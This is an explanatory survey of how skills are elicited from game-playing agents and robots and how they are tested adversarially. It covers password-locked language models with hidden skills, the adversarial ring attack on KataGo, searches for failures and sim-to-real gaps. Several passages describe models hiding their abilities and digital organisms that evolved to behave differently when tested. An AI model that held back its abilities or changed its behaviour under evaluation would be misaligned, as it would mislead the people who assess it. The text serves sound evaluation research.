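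Performance collapsed during fine-tuning with three standard algorithms. The researchers' own method learned to walk at the target speeds within 40,000 steps, or about 800 seconds of robot time. For safety, the robot always carried out the policy's average action, while random exploration took place inside a learned model of the robot. This rule may have put the standard algorithms at a disadvantage, since they normally explore by trying varied actions. Still, a tester who had used only those algorithms under the same safety rule would have underestimated what a pretrained controller could achieve.

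Fine-tuning succeeded partly because the researchers had built the robot's shape, mass and equations of motion into their model. When they replaced this model with an ordinary neural network, fine-tuning failed. The pretrained policy was also important. Without any pretraining, the robot mostly learned to stand still, even with the physics-based model. When the researchers pretrained only the policy, the robot took longer to learn to walk but eventually succeeded.

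Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a deliberately weak controller on a real robot. It had worked in both simulators but failed on the hardware. After 80 to 590 seconds of real data, the robot stood more upright and walked more smoothly, though the training took several hours in total.

A fairer way to measure the benefit of pretraining is to train a pretrained network and a new one on the same data. *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026) describes such a comparison on five tasks, including hanging up mugs and stacking cups. Each network learned from one to two hours of demonstrations per task on a real robot. On all five tasks, in 20 trials per trained network, the one pretrained in simulation made more progress on average than the one trained from scratch. Because the demonstrations showed both networks how to do the task, the result measures how much pretraining helps a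 network learn, not whether it can find the solution alone. The objects also resembled those in the simulator.

Pretraining does not always help. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents pretrained on low-quality data and then fine-tuned on better data performed no better after 250,000 learning steps than agents trained from scratch.

Very broad pretraining can make later learning harder. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained agents to combine objects according to recipes in a grid world. Agents that had seen more varied tasks lost less of their success rate when the tasks changed. But over ten successive sets of tasks, the agents that saw the most varied tasks levelled off at lower success rates on new tasks, while they kept improving on old ones they no longer practised. The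 researchers found the same pattern in Kinetix.

An agent may fail to improve because its network has become slow to learn, not because it lacked or forgot the skill. To check this, a tester can fine-tune the same agent on a different task that a fresh network learns easily. If the agent struggles there too, its failure on the main task is harder to interpret. The tester should also report success at the start of fine-tuning separately from the later gain, since the two can move in opposite directions.

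### Separating finding from teaching

When a pretrained agent learns a task faster than a fresh network, it could be because it can already find routes or just because it can already tell walls from floor. Comparing both with a third network helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the maze agent, trained with cheese at the top right, now has to reach cheese at the bottom left. The third network was trained in the same mazes, but only to move around without bumping into walls, so it has never had to find a route. The figures below are invented averages over five training runs.

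| Starting network | Success before fine-tuning | Success after 10,000 episodes | Episodes needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | 2% | 94% | 6,000 |
| Wall-avoiding network | 0.1% | 4% | 150,000 |
| Fresh network | 0.1% | 1% | 200,000 |

The tester begins by running each network 1,000 times without training. The maze agent succeeds 20 times and the fresh network once, so the maze agent's rare successes are probably not luck. If it had never succeeded, the tester could say with 95% confidence only that its success rate was below about 0.3%. Even a true rate of zero wouldn't show that the agent can't learn the task, since the general agent in Kinetix failed the hopping and walking levels before fine-tuning and then learned them better than fresh networks did.

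The tester also sets a limit on training in advance, here 10,000 episodes, or 5% of what the fresh network needs. Only the maze agent succeeds within this limit. The wall-avoiding network needs 50,000 fewer episodes than the fresh one, while the maze agent needs 194,000 fewer. Recognising walls therefore explains only part of the maze agent's head start, and the rest probably comes from something closer to route-finding.

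The fresh network may have spent some of its 200,000 episodes waiting for its first rewards, as in Car-Ramp. At a success rate of 0.1%, it finds the cheese about once in 1,000 episodes, while the maze agent finds it once in 50. To measure this effect, the tester can repeat the experiment with some episodes starting two squares from the cheese. If the fresh network then needs 40,000 episodes and the maze agent 5,000, the maze agent's advantage has shrunk from a factor of 33 to a factor of 8. The smaller figure is a better estimate of how much the agent already knew about getting to the cheese, because the larger one also includes its advantage in finding rewards.

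No particular ratio marks the boundary between finding a skill and teaching it. Donoway and colleagues warn that neither the number of examples nor the shape of the learning curve cleanly separates the two. One example can be enough if a model already knows several rules and only has to learn which one applies. But a sudden jump in performance late in training can come from teaching. If a task has ten parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to see all ten. An agent that needs every part would fail until then and then suddenly succeed, even though it had learned each part from nothing.

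A tester can also limit how many parameters fine-tuning may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters of a language model recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Training so few parameters leaves less room to teach the model a complicated skill. A similar limit could be useful for game-playing agents and robots, but a failure under it would be hard to interpret until someone had tried it on agents with known skills.

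### Hidden skills in language models

Researchers have created language models with known skills to test fine-tuning as a way of recovering hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the password. The score with the password showed how well the model could do, so they could measure how much of the hidden skill fine-tuning recovered without the password.

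A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration usually restored most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even some that the researchers had locked with different passwords. *The Elicitation Game* tested skills hidden in a way that was harder to undo, and on a coding task only fine-tuning recovered them. *Bits That Count* reports that language models need orders of magnitude less information to show a skill they already have than to learn a new one to a comparable level.

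Fine-tuning may be a less reliable test for game-playing agents and robots than these results suggest, for several reasons. Good demonstrations are easy to write for many language tasks. For a robot, a demonstration has to be a sequence of motor commands that suits its body, and there may be no person or program that can produce one. Poor demonstrations worked less well even for language models. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked models often stayed well below their hidden ability, however many answers they were trained on.

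If the tester has only a reward, the agent must sometimes succeed by itself. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden coding skill, but it worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model. It failed when the locked model produced random text, because such a model, like the fresh networks on Car-Ramp, had no successes to reinforce.

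The hidden skills may also have been unusually easy to find. In most of the experiments, the researchers had just trained the model to perform the task well with the password, so the skill was probably still prominent in the network. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Language models have also learned a vast range of tasks, and a demonstration may only have to indicate which one the tester wants. An agent that has only played one game has far fewer skills for a demonstration to select from.

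The same kind of test is possible with a simulated agent. For example, a researcher could train a maze agent to take the shortest route when a lamp is on and to wander when it is off, then measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the shortest route with the lamp off. Wołczyk and colleagues came close to such a test with a robot arm that they knew could already do the last two stages of its task. The arm lost those skills during plain fine-tuning before it could use them.

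## Adversarial tests: trained opponents and searches for failure

A tester can avoid damaging an agent's skills by freezing its weights and training something else, such as an opponent that learns to make that agent fail. Researchers call the opponent an adversarial policy and the frozen agent the victim. Because the victim doesn't learn during the test, an opponent that finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

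In 2020, Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies, opponents trained to beat an existing agent, in simulated sports between two humanoid figures. The victims had learned by self-play, against copies of themselves. The adversarial policies beat them with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. In one game, the victim had to run past its opponent, and it did much better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it. The victim could evidently still run, but seeing the opponent's strange poses disrupted its movements.

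These victims played their sports worse than people do, so their weakness might have come from poor training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a much stronger agent had similar weaknesses by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

### Exploitability

The standard measure of such a weakness is exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would win against a strategy than it would win against perfect play. For a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives a definition that amounts to

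$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma)=\max_{\tau}u(\tau,\sigma)-v^*.$$

Here $u(\tau,\sigma)$ is an opponent's average result when it plays strategy $\tau$ against strategy $\sigma$, and $v^*$ is its average result when both sides play perfectly.

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so $v^*$ is 0. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. No opponent can do better, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. An opponent who always plays rock averages 0, so a tester who tried only that opponent would miss the weakness.

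Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can compute the best opponent, but a trained opponent's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. If that opponent plays Black and White equally often, the game value $v^*$ averages 0, and a 97% win rate means that exploitability is at least $0.97-0.03=0.94$ out of a maximum of 1.

### Training an attacker for KataGo

KataGo learned Go by self-play and, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a search program. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players.

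Their attacker used the same kind of network and search as KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. To predict KataGo's replies, its search used KataGo's network instead of its own. The attacker started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the finished program, so it first played early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that used more search.

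The attacker had grey-box access, meaning it could run the victim's network on any position and see the output, but could not read the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access. The researchers didn't need to know which games KataGo had learned from, although its published earlier versions made the attacker's training easier.

Wang and colleagues examined whether their attackers had found a weakness in KataGo or had simply become better at Go. Training the main attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), which they estimated at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. If it had won by playing good Go, it would have beaten the amateurs too.

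The first successful attack exploited a technicality in the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules that KataGo used give a player no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The attacker left stones scattered in KataGo's territory and tricked it into passing too early. After only 20.4 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, so the researchers trained a new one.

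### The ring of stones

The second attacker found a more serious weakness. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the opponent removes the whole group from the board by filling the last empty point next to it. A group is normally safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

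The attacker first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would. Instead it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

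This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games with it against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. The weakness is therefore a general misjudgement of rings that a person can describe and exploit.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity in two positions that were identical except for one stone that broke the ring. Activity was similar in the 25th layer, but a few channels in the 26th differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests where in the network the misjudgement arises but doesn't explain it.

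### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with a ring, 0.08% in December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others.

After the extra training designed to stop it, the original attacker no longer won any games. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended program, using 8% of the compute used for the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%. It still used a ring, with only slight changes. A separate attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing.

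For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training the attacker and training the victim for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In each round, it quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that attacker using moderate search. But an attacker that made a slightly different ring could beat it again, even though a person would find the new ring no harder to deal with.

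The nine rounds of attack took 18 times as much compute as the nine rounds of defence, so finding new attacks was the bottleneck. The defence also weakened the victim, which lost 66% of games to the undefended KataGo it had started from, with both programs at 4,096 visits.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo's convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. With 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of top human players, but it also misjudged rings.

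The table shows how often the attackers won. The compute column compares each attacker's training compute with the victim's, counting the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from. A dash marks a combination missing from the main results.

| Victim | Attacker | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 10% | – | 97% | – |
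| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Victim after nine rounds | New attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467% | – | – | 78% |

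The first row has 10% instead of Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The 467% figure overstates the compute needed to beat the transformer, since most of it was used to train the original attacker. Retraining that attacker took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for all of the transformer's training. That is still a far larger share than the other attacks needed, so the transformer result shows that the weakness exists but not that it can be exploited with little compute.

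### More search for the victim

More search made every victim harder to beat, but the size of the effect varied widely. Against the victim with nine rounds of defence, the new attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096 visits. The attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A tester who had tried only the new attacker might have concluded that 4,096 visits made the victim safe.

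The original attack won 82% of games against the undefended KataGo at a million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

One likely reason search helps so little is that the network guides it. If the network rates a ring as safe, the search rarely visits the moves that lead to the ring's capture. Some attacks may depend on mistakes that a slightly deeper search corrects, while others depend on a misjudgement that persists many moves ahead.

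Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo and its defended versions against retrained and new attackers, which had trained only against victims using at most 1,024 visits. Some attackers still beat victims using 65,536 visits while others failed at 4,096, and the researchers could not reliably explain the difference.

### Newer networks and training methods

Networks that mix convolutional and transformer layers may do better than purely convolutional ones. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two types of layer and played 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The original attacker won 70.44% of these games against a convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker, however, and KataGo's defended versions had also resisted the original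 attacker before losing to a retrained one.

After the transformer result, Tseng and colleagues suggested that self-play was a likely cause of the weakness, since an agent that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million games between strong human players, without any self-play, and the convolutional one still usually failed. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so the cause may be a lack of relevant examples rather than self-play itself.

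KataGo's developers released the first version with transformer support in July 2026 and began moving the main training run to transformers in August. They report that the new networks are stronger and more efficient. But KataGo's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, and the original attack showed that a program can do very well in such games and still misjudge rings of stones.

Other researchers have tried to make agents trained by self-play harder to exploit. *GARIP* (2026) compares training methods in small games by freezing each agent, training a new opponent against it and recording how well the opponent does. In a coin-collecting game, two methods that stabilise self-play produced agents much harder to exploit than those from plain self-play. Plain self-play did best in one board game, where the new opponent won 25% of games against the plain self-play agent and between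 43% and 87% against agents trained with three stabilising methods. The best training method therefore depends on the game, and these games are far simpler than Go.

### Attacks that change the task

In the coin-collecting game, an agent can also look robust by being passive, which gives an opponent little to exploit. In cooperative games, a passive attacker can distort the result. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that every victim in one such game scored zero when partnered with an ordinary attacker, because the attacker did not collect coins. No partner could have done well, so the scores don't measure the victims' robustness. The paper's method requires the attacker to play in a way that would be sensible with some possible partner. Attackers trained this way still found weaknesses in several victims.

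An attacker may also have powers that no normal opponent has. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker chooses when to remove some of the victim's legal moves. The victim may then lose because it lacks those moves, not because it plays badly, so the paper compares these attacks with random removals. In one run on a small poker game, the victim's average reward was −0.30 before the attack. It rose to +1.0 while the attacker was still experimenting, and a tester who stopped then would have thought that the attack helped the victim. By episode 15,000, the average reward had fallen to −0.51.

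### Searching for failures in place of an opponent

Many agents have no opponent, and their failures depend on where they start. The simplest test is to start the agent in random situations and count how often it fails, but this is slow when failures are rare. If a robot falls in one episode out of a million, the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})}\approx 3\text{ million}.$$

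If a robot falls on average once per million episodes, there is a 37% chance of seeing no falls in the first million. About 3 million episodes are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which would take a single robot 347 days at ten seconds per episode. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 falls, or 100 million episodes.

Uesato and colleagues proposed a faster method in 2018. Earlier versions of an agent, saved during its training, fail more often than the finished one, so a second network can learn from them which situations are dangerous. The tester then concentrates on these situations and adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for that selection. In simulated driving and humanoid control, the method found failures and estimated their rate many times faster than random testing.

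Suppose that 1% of starting situations account for 90% of the falls. Within that 1%, the robot falls about once in 11,000 episodes, so about 33,000 episodes, instead of three million, give a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The tester multiplies the fall rate found there by 0.01 to get those situations' contribution to the overall rate. The other 10% of falls happen in the remaining situations, so the tester can't skip those entirely.

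The method requires saved earlier versions of the agent, and it works best if the finished agent fails in the same situations as they did, which isn't guaranteed. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early version of KataGo worked poorly against the final one.

A tester without saved versions can start with the situations that look hardest. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes a method that places each new test in one of the largest gaps between earlier tests and favours whatever region the tester expects to be difficult. For an agent that balances a pole on a cart, this means starting with the pole tilted and moving quickly. The table compares this method with random testing and with MDPFuzz, a method partly guided by low rewards. The last three columns give the average number of tests needed to find the first failure.

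| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random | Hardest first | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 164 | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Driving up a hill | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Making a humanoid walk | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

MDPFuzz did worse than random testing on the pole because every successful episode earned exactly 500 points, so the reward could not be used to tell which successes had nearly been failures. On the hill, rewards were low near the failures, which helped MDPFuzz find them quickly. However, its count of 96 seems to leave out the 2,000 successful runs it needed as preparation. With those included, it would have done little better than random testing.

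Lin and colleagues also checked that other agents could succeed from the hardest starting points. Without this check, a search for failures may find only impossible tasks. When they mapped the failures of several agents, they found clusters in the regions they had expected to be difficult and isolated failures elsewhere. Starting a search with the hardest cases finds the clusters quickly but doesn't speed up finding the isolated failures, which may be more likely to surprise a robot's owner.

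*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches multi-agent games for a varied collection of situations that a fixed agent handles badly. It doesn't train an attacker, so it takes much less compute than the attacks on KataGo. Karnik and colleagues (2024) searched over written instructions for robots, using a vision-language model to write new ones. Leading robot policies failed or behaved unsafely on many of these instructions.

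### What a win or a failed attack shows

Elicitation looks for the conditions under which an agent does best, while an adversarial test looks for those under which it does worst. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of opponents and starting situations that the tester allows, the test tries to find

$$W_{\mathcal{E}}(\pi,T)=\min_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\Pr(\text{success on }T\mid\pi,e).$$

A win by an attacker puts an upper limit on this minimum. The 2022 version of KataGo won only about 3% of games against the ring attack at 4,096 visits, so it could not reliably beat every legal opponent. Those losses don't cast doubt on its results against professionals, who played ordinary Go. The results against professionals are enough for a buyer who wants a training partner, but not for someone betting on the program against anonymous opponents.

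Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter test than whether a program loses, since a program without defects can still lose to a stronger player. A program fails the test if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point in the game and consistently get a much better result. Every defended program they examined failed, because an amateur could have captured the stones inside the ring.

KataGo's failure in ring positions counts against its reliability. These positions are probably unfamiliar to KataGo, as an upside-down picture is to a navigating agent, but they aren't artificial, because the attacker reached them by legal moves from the start of a game and KataGo built the rings itself. The failure doesn't show that KataGo lacks a general ability to judge which groups are safe, since it could hardly beat professionals without one.

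A failed attack is much weaker evidence about an agent than a successful one. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the attackers from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, but the ninth-round attacker later beat all of those victims. The original ring attacker also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before its win rate suddenly rose. Years of public use don't prove that an agent is robust either. Go players had studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited the ring.

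Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by the least compute needed to train a successful attacker. Any successful attack sets an upper limit on this number, but a failed attack doesn't set a firm lower limit, because a better method might have succeeded with less compute. The choice of starting weights can matter more than the compute budget. When the researchers started an attacker from KataGo's own weights, its win rate in training stayed flat for 50 million steps.

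A report of a failed attack should therefore state the compute, the starting weights, the number of separate attempts and how much search the victim used. As with a failed search for prompts, the result is stronger evidence if the tester has checked that the method works, for example by measuring how often it finds the ring attack against the 2022 version of KataGo with the same budget.

### Searching for hidden skills

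In principle, a tester can reverse the search and look for opponents or situations in which an agent does unexpectedly well. But the search may make the task easier instead of bringing out a skill. For example, an opponent trained to maximise the agent's wins would learn to lose on purpose, and a search over mazes would select those with the cheese next to the agent.

One remedy is to subtract a simple program's success rate from the agent's. Suppose the maze agent finds the cheese in 95% of mazes of one kind, and a program that moves at random finds it in 90%. These mazes score only 5 points. If the agent succeeds in 60% of mazes of another kind and the program in 2%, those mazes score 58 points, and the agent's success in them is much better evidence of skill. As with any search for a maximum, the tester then has to confirm the result on fresh mazes.

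Such a search also needs some early success to guide it. If the agent fails in every situation the tester first tries, those situations all score about the same, and the search has no more guidance than MDPFuzz had with the pole. Searches over prompts have worked partly because the default prompt was often nearly good enough, as when Li and colleagues got a loaded robot to stand on one leg.

The adversarial experiments offer some indirect evidence that searching for failures can help testers find hidden skills. The new attacker found positions in which the victim with nine rounds of defence usually lost at 512 visits. With the same weights and 4,096 visits, the victim won 96% of games against it. The running figure in the simulated sport recovered much of its skill once it could no longer see its opponent. In both cases, the attack exposed a failure in the agent's default behaviour, and changing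 the computing time or the input then showed that the agent could do better.

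## From the simulator to robots and public play

KataGo's attackers played it under the same rules it had trained on. A robot controller faces different conditions as soon as it runs on a robot, because no simulator exactly reproduces real motors, surfaces and cameras. Its simulated score may overstate its ability on a real robot if a skill depends on an error in the simulated physics, or understate it if, for example, the policy works well with real camera images but poorly with simulated ones.

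### Skills that depend on simulator errors

In the hide-and-seek experiment, Baker and colleagues found that the seekers learned to ride on boxes after 380 million episodes, by which time the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. A seeker would bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, and a box moves with an agent that is holding it from on top.

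Only riding the box depends on unrealistic physics. Fetching a box, putting it next to a ramp and climbing on top would also work in a real room. To find out what the seekers can do without riding, a tester could let agents push themselves only while they touch the ground, and check whether the seekers still get into the shelter.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by copying the best ones with random changes. Evolution and reinforcement learning both favour whatever behaviour raises the score, even if it exploits an error in the simulator. One simulator used larger time steps for soft robots with fewer cells, to save computation. Robots evolved with so few cells that they sank slightly into the ground between steps, and they moved along because the simulator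 kept pushing them back out.

Another program was supposed to stop aircraft gently on a carrier. Instead, it applied a force whose value was too large for the computer to store, so the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The program got a perfect score without learning any useful skills, whereas the seekers had learned several.

A tester can look for such exploits by changing details that shouldn't matter to a physical skill. Smaller time steps, for example, should stop the soft robots' drifting but barely affect a robot that really walks. Running the agent in a second simulator with different errors also helps, but both simulators may leave out the same physical details. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) gives examples: motors that respond differently as they heat up, unpredictable delays between parts of the robot, and soft feet, which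 most simulators treat as rigid.

A policy that scores higher in simulation can be less suitable for a robot. Hu and colleagues found that foot-dragging prevented their policies from transferring smoothly to hardware. Their penalty for unnatural gaits reduced the dragging but, without the new exploration method, severely lowered the simulated scores. A tester comparing only those scores would have chosen the policy trained without the penalty, which dragged its feet.

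### Organisms that "played dead"

An agent may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Lehman and colleagues describe this in digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for resources. These organisms evolved rather than learning by reinforcement.

The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent mutations that made them copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while but then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs while copying quickly everywhere else.

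Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the ordinary one. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

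The test created this behaviour by deleting every organism that copied itself quickly while being tested. Testing a frozen policy once doesn't have this effect. But a developer who trains a reinforcement-learning agent on its test results, or repeatedly keeps only the versions that pass, could produce the same behaviour if the agent's observations differ between testing and use.

Replaying inputs recorded in ordinary use would expose an agent that reacts to the test's special inputs. Exposing an agent that varies its behaviour at random requires repeated tests. An organism that performed the tasks half the time would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking slow in all of ten independent runs.

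### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

Developers can't remove every error from a simulator, but domain randomization can prepare an agent for some of them. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train a controller for a five-fingered robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). An ordinary program worked out the solution to the cube, so the experiment tested the hand's dexterity rather than its puzzle-solving. The hand had to turn the top face or flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

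Training started in one simulated environment that matched measurements of the real hand. The training program then widened the range of each physical property, such as friction or cube size. It repeatedly set one property to the edge of its range and measured the policy's average performance there, widening the range if the average was high enough and narrowing it if it was too low. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s² (about 9.8 on Earth) and the cube's mass between 36 and 158 grams.

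Each trial on the real robot hand used the same sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips, which is as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. The best policy, which had trained for months, completed all 43 steps in 2 of 10 trials and at least 22 steps in 6 of 10. In these trials, sensors built into the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the hand used cameras to determine the angles instead, the same policy completed 22 steps in 2 of 10 trials and never finished the sequence.

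With only ten trials, the true success rate for the full sequence could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The 20% also understates the hand's skill at single steps. If all 43 steps were equally hard and independent, the hand would need to succeed at each one about 96% of the time to complete 20% of full sequences.

Akkaya and colleagues compared simulated and real performance on an easier task, turning a block to one target position after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. The table gives the average number of targets reached in 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

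| Policy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges chosen by hand, two weeks of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widening ranges, two weeks of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widening ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |
| Earlier policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Earlier policy, repeated test | 33.8 | 4.0 |

The first two policies differed only in the ranges they trained with. The one with fixed, manually chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation, but the other reached about five times as many targets on the real hand. The simulated test used those same fixed ranges, so the fixed-range policy's high score was little evidence of how it would cope with new conditions.

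The last two rows come from one policy, before and after the researchers changed the robot and the simulator. A result on real hardware may therefore hold only for one robot in one condition.

The gap was even larger for the network that located the Rubik's cube in camera images. This network learned from labelled images rather than by reinforcement. Without randomization, its error in the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

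### Adapting to a broken joint

The hand's policy has memory, so it can adjust to a particular hand and cube while its weights stay fixed. A tester may not notice this ability unless something changes during a trial. Akkaya and colleagues therefore ran 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips each and disturbed the policy after the 10th and 30th flips.

Without any disturbance, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the network's memory, the next flip took longer, but the hand then sped up again. When they disabled a random joint, the hand failed much more often at first and then gradually less often. It never did quite as well as a hand with a joint disabled from the start, which itself never fully matched an intact hand.

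Erasing the memory gives the clearest evidence of adaptation, because the hand and cube stayed the same. The researchers also averaged times only over trials that reached 50 flips, so the apparent speedup can't have come just from the hardest trials ending early. The falling failure rate after a joint broke is less convincing, because trials with the worst damage probably failed first, leaving the easier ones.

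The researchers also trained a probe to predict from the network's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a trial, the probe did hardly better than guessing. After the hand had manipulated the cube for a while, it was right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, it was right only 50–60% of the time, perhaps because mass matters less for this task.

The researchers tested the real hand with a rubber glove on, with some fingers tied together, and with a blanket over it. The policy still managed several turns and flips each time, but they didn't measure its success rate. The only measurements showing that it adapts to a broken joint come from simulation.

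A tester should let a policy like this get some practice within each trial before measuring its best performance. If the tester cleared its memory before every flip, the test would measure only its slow initial performance.

### Predicting real results from simulated ones

To measure how well a simulator predicts reality, researchers run several policies in both and compare the scores. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, use the Pearson correlation,

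$$r=\frac{\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(S_i-\bar S)^2}},$$

where $R_i$ is the real score of policy $i$, $S_i$ is its simulated score, and the bars mark averages. The correlation is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. They also calculate how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, they find the largest real difference between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then average these differences.

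Simulated and real scores can correlate fairly well even when the simulator badly misranks a policy. Akkaya and colleagues ran seven policies on their updated robot, and the correlation between the simulated and real averages works out at about 0.69. Yet the policy with fixed ranges came third in simulation and sixth on the real hand. The correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores. If every real success rate were half the simulated one, $r$ would still be 1.

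Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, studied walking controllers that were trained entirely by reinforcement learning and took no language commands. They saved 13 versions from late in training, when the reward had mostly levelled off, and tested each by having a real Unitree G1 step in place. They compared the versions' ranking on the robot with several predicted rankings, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

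The training reward was negatively correlated with real performance. Scores from a second simulator, set up to match the laboratory as closely as possible, had a correlation of less than 0.25 with real performance, which could easily be chance with 13 policies. One likely reason is that the policies were about equally good, so small errors could change their ranking. A simulator that can tell good controllers from bad ones may still be useless for choosing among the good ones.

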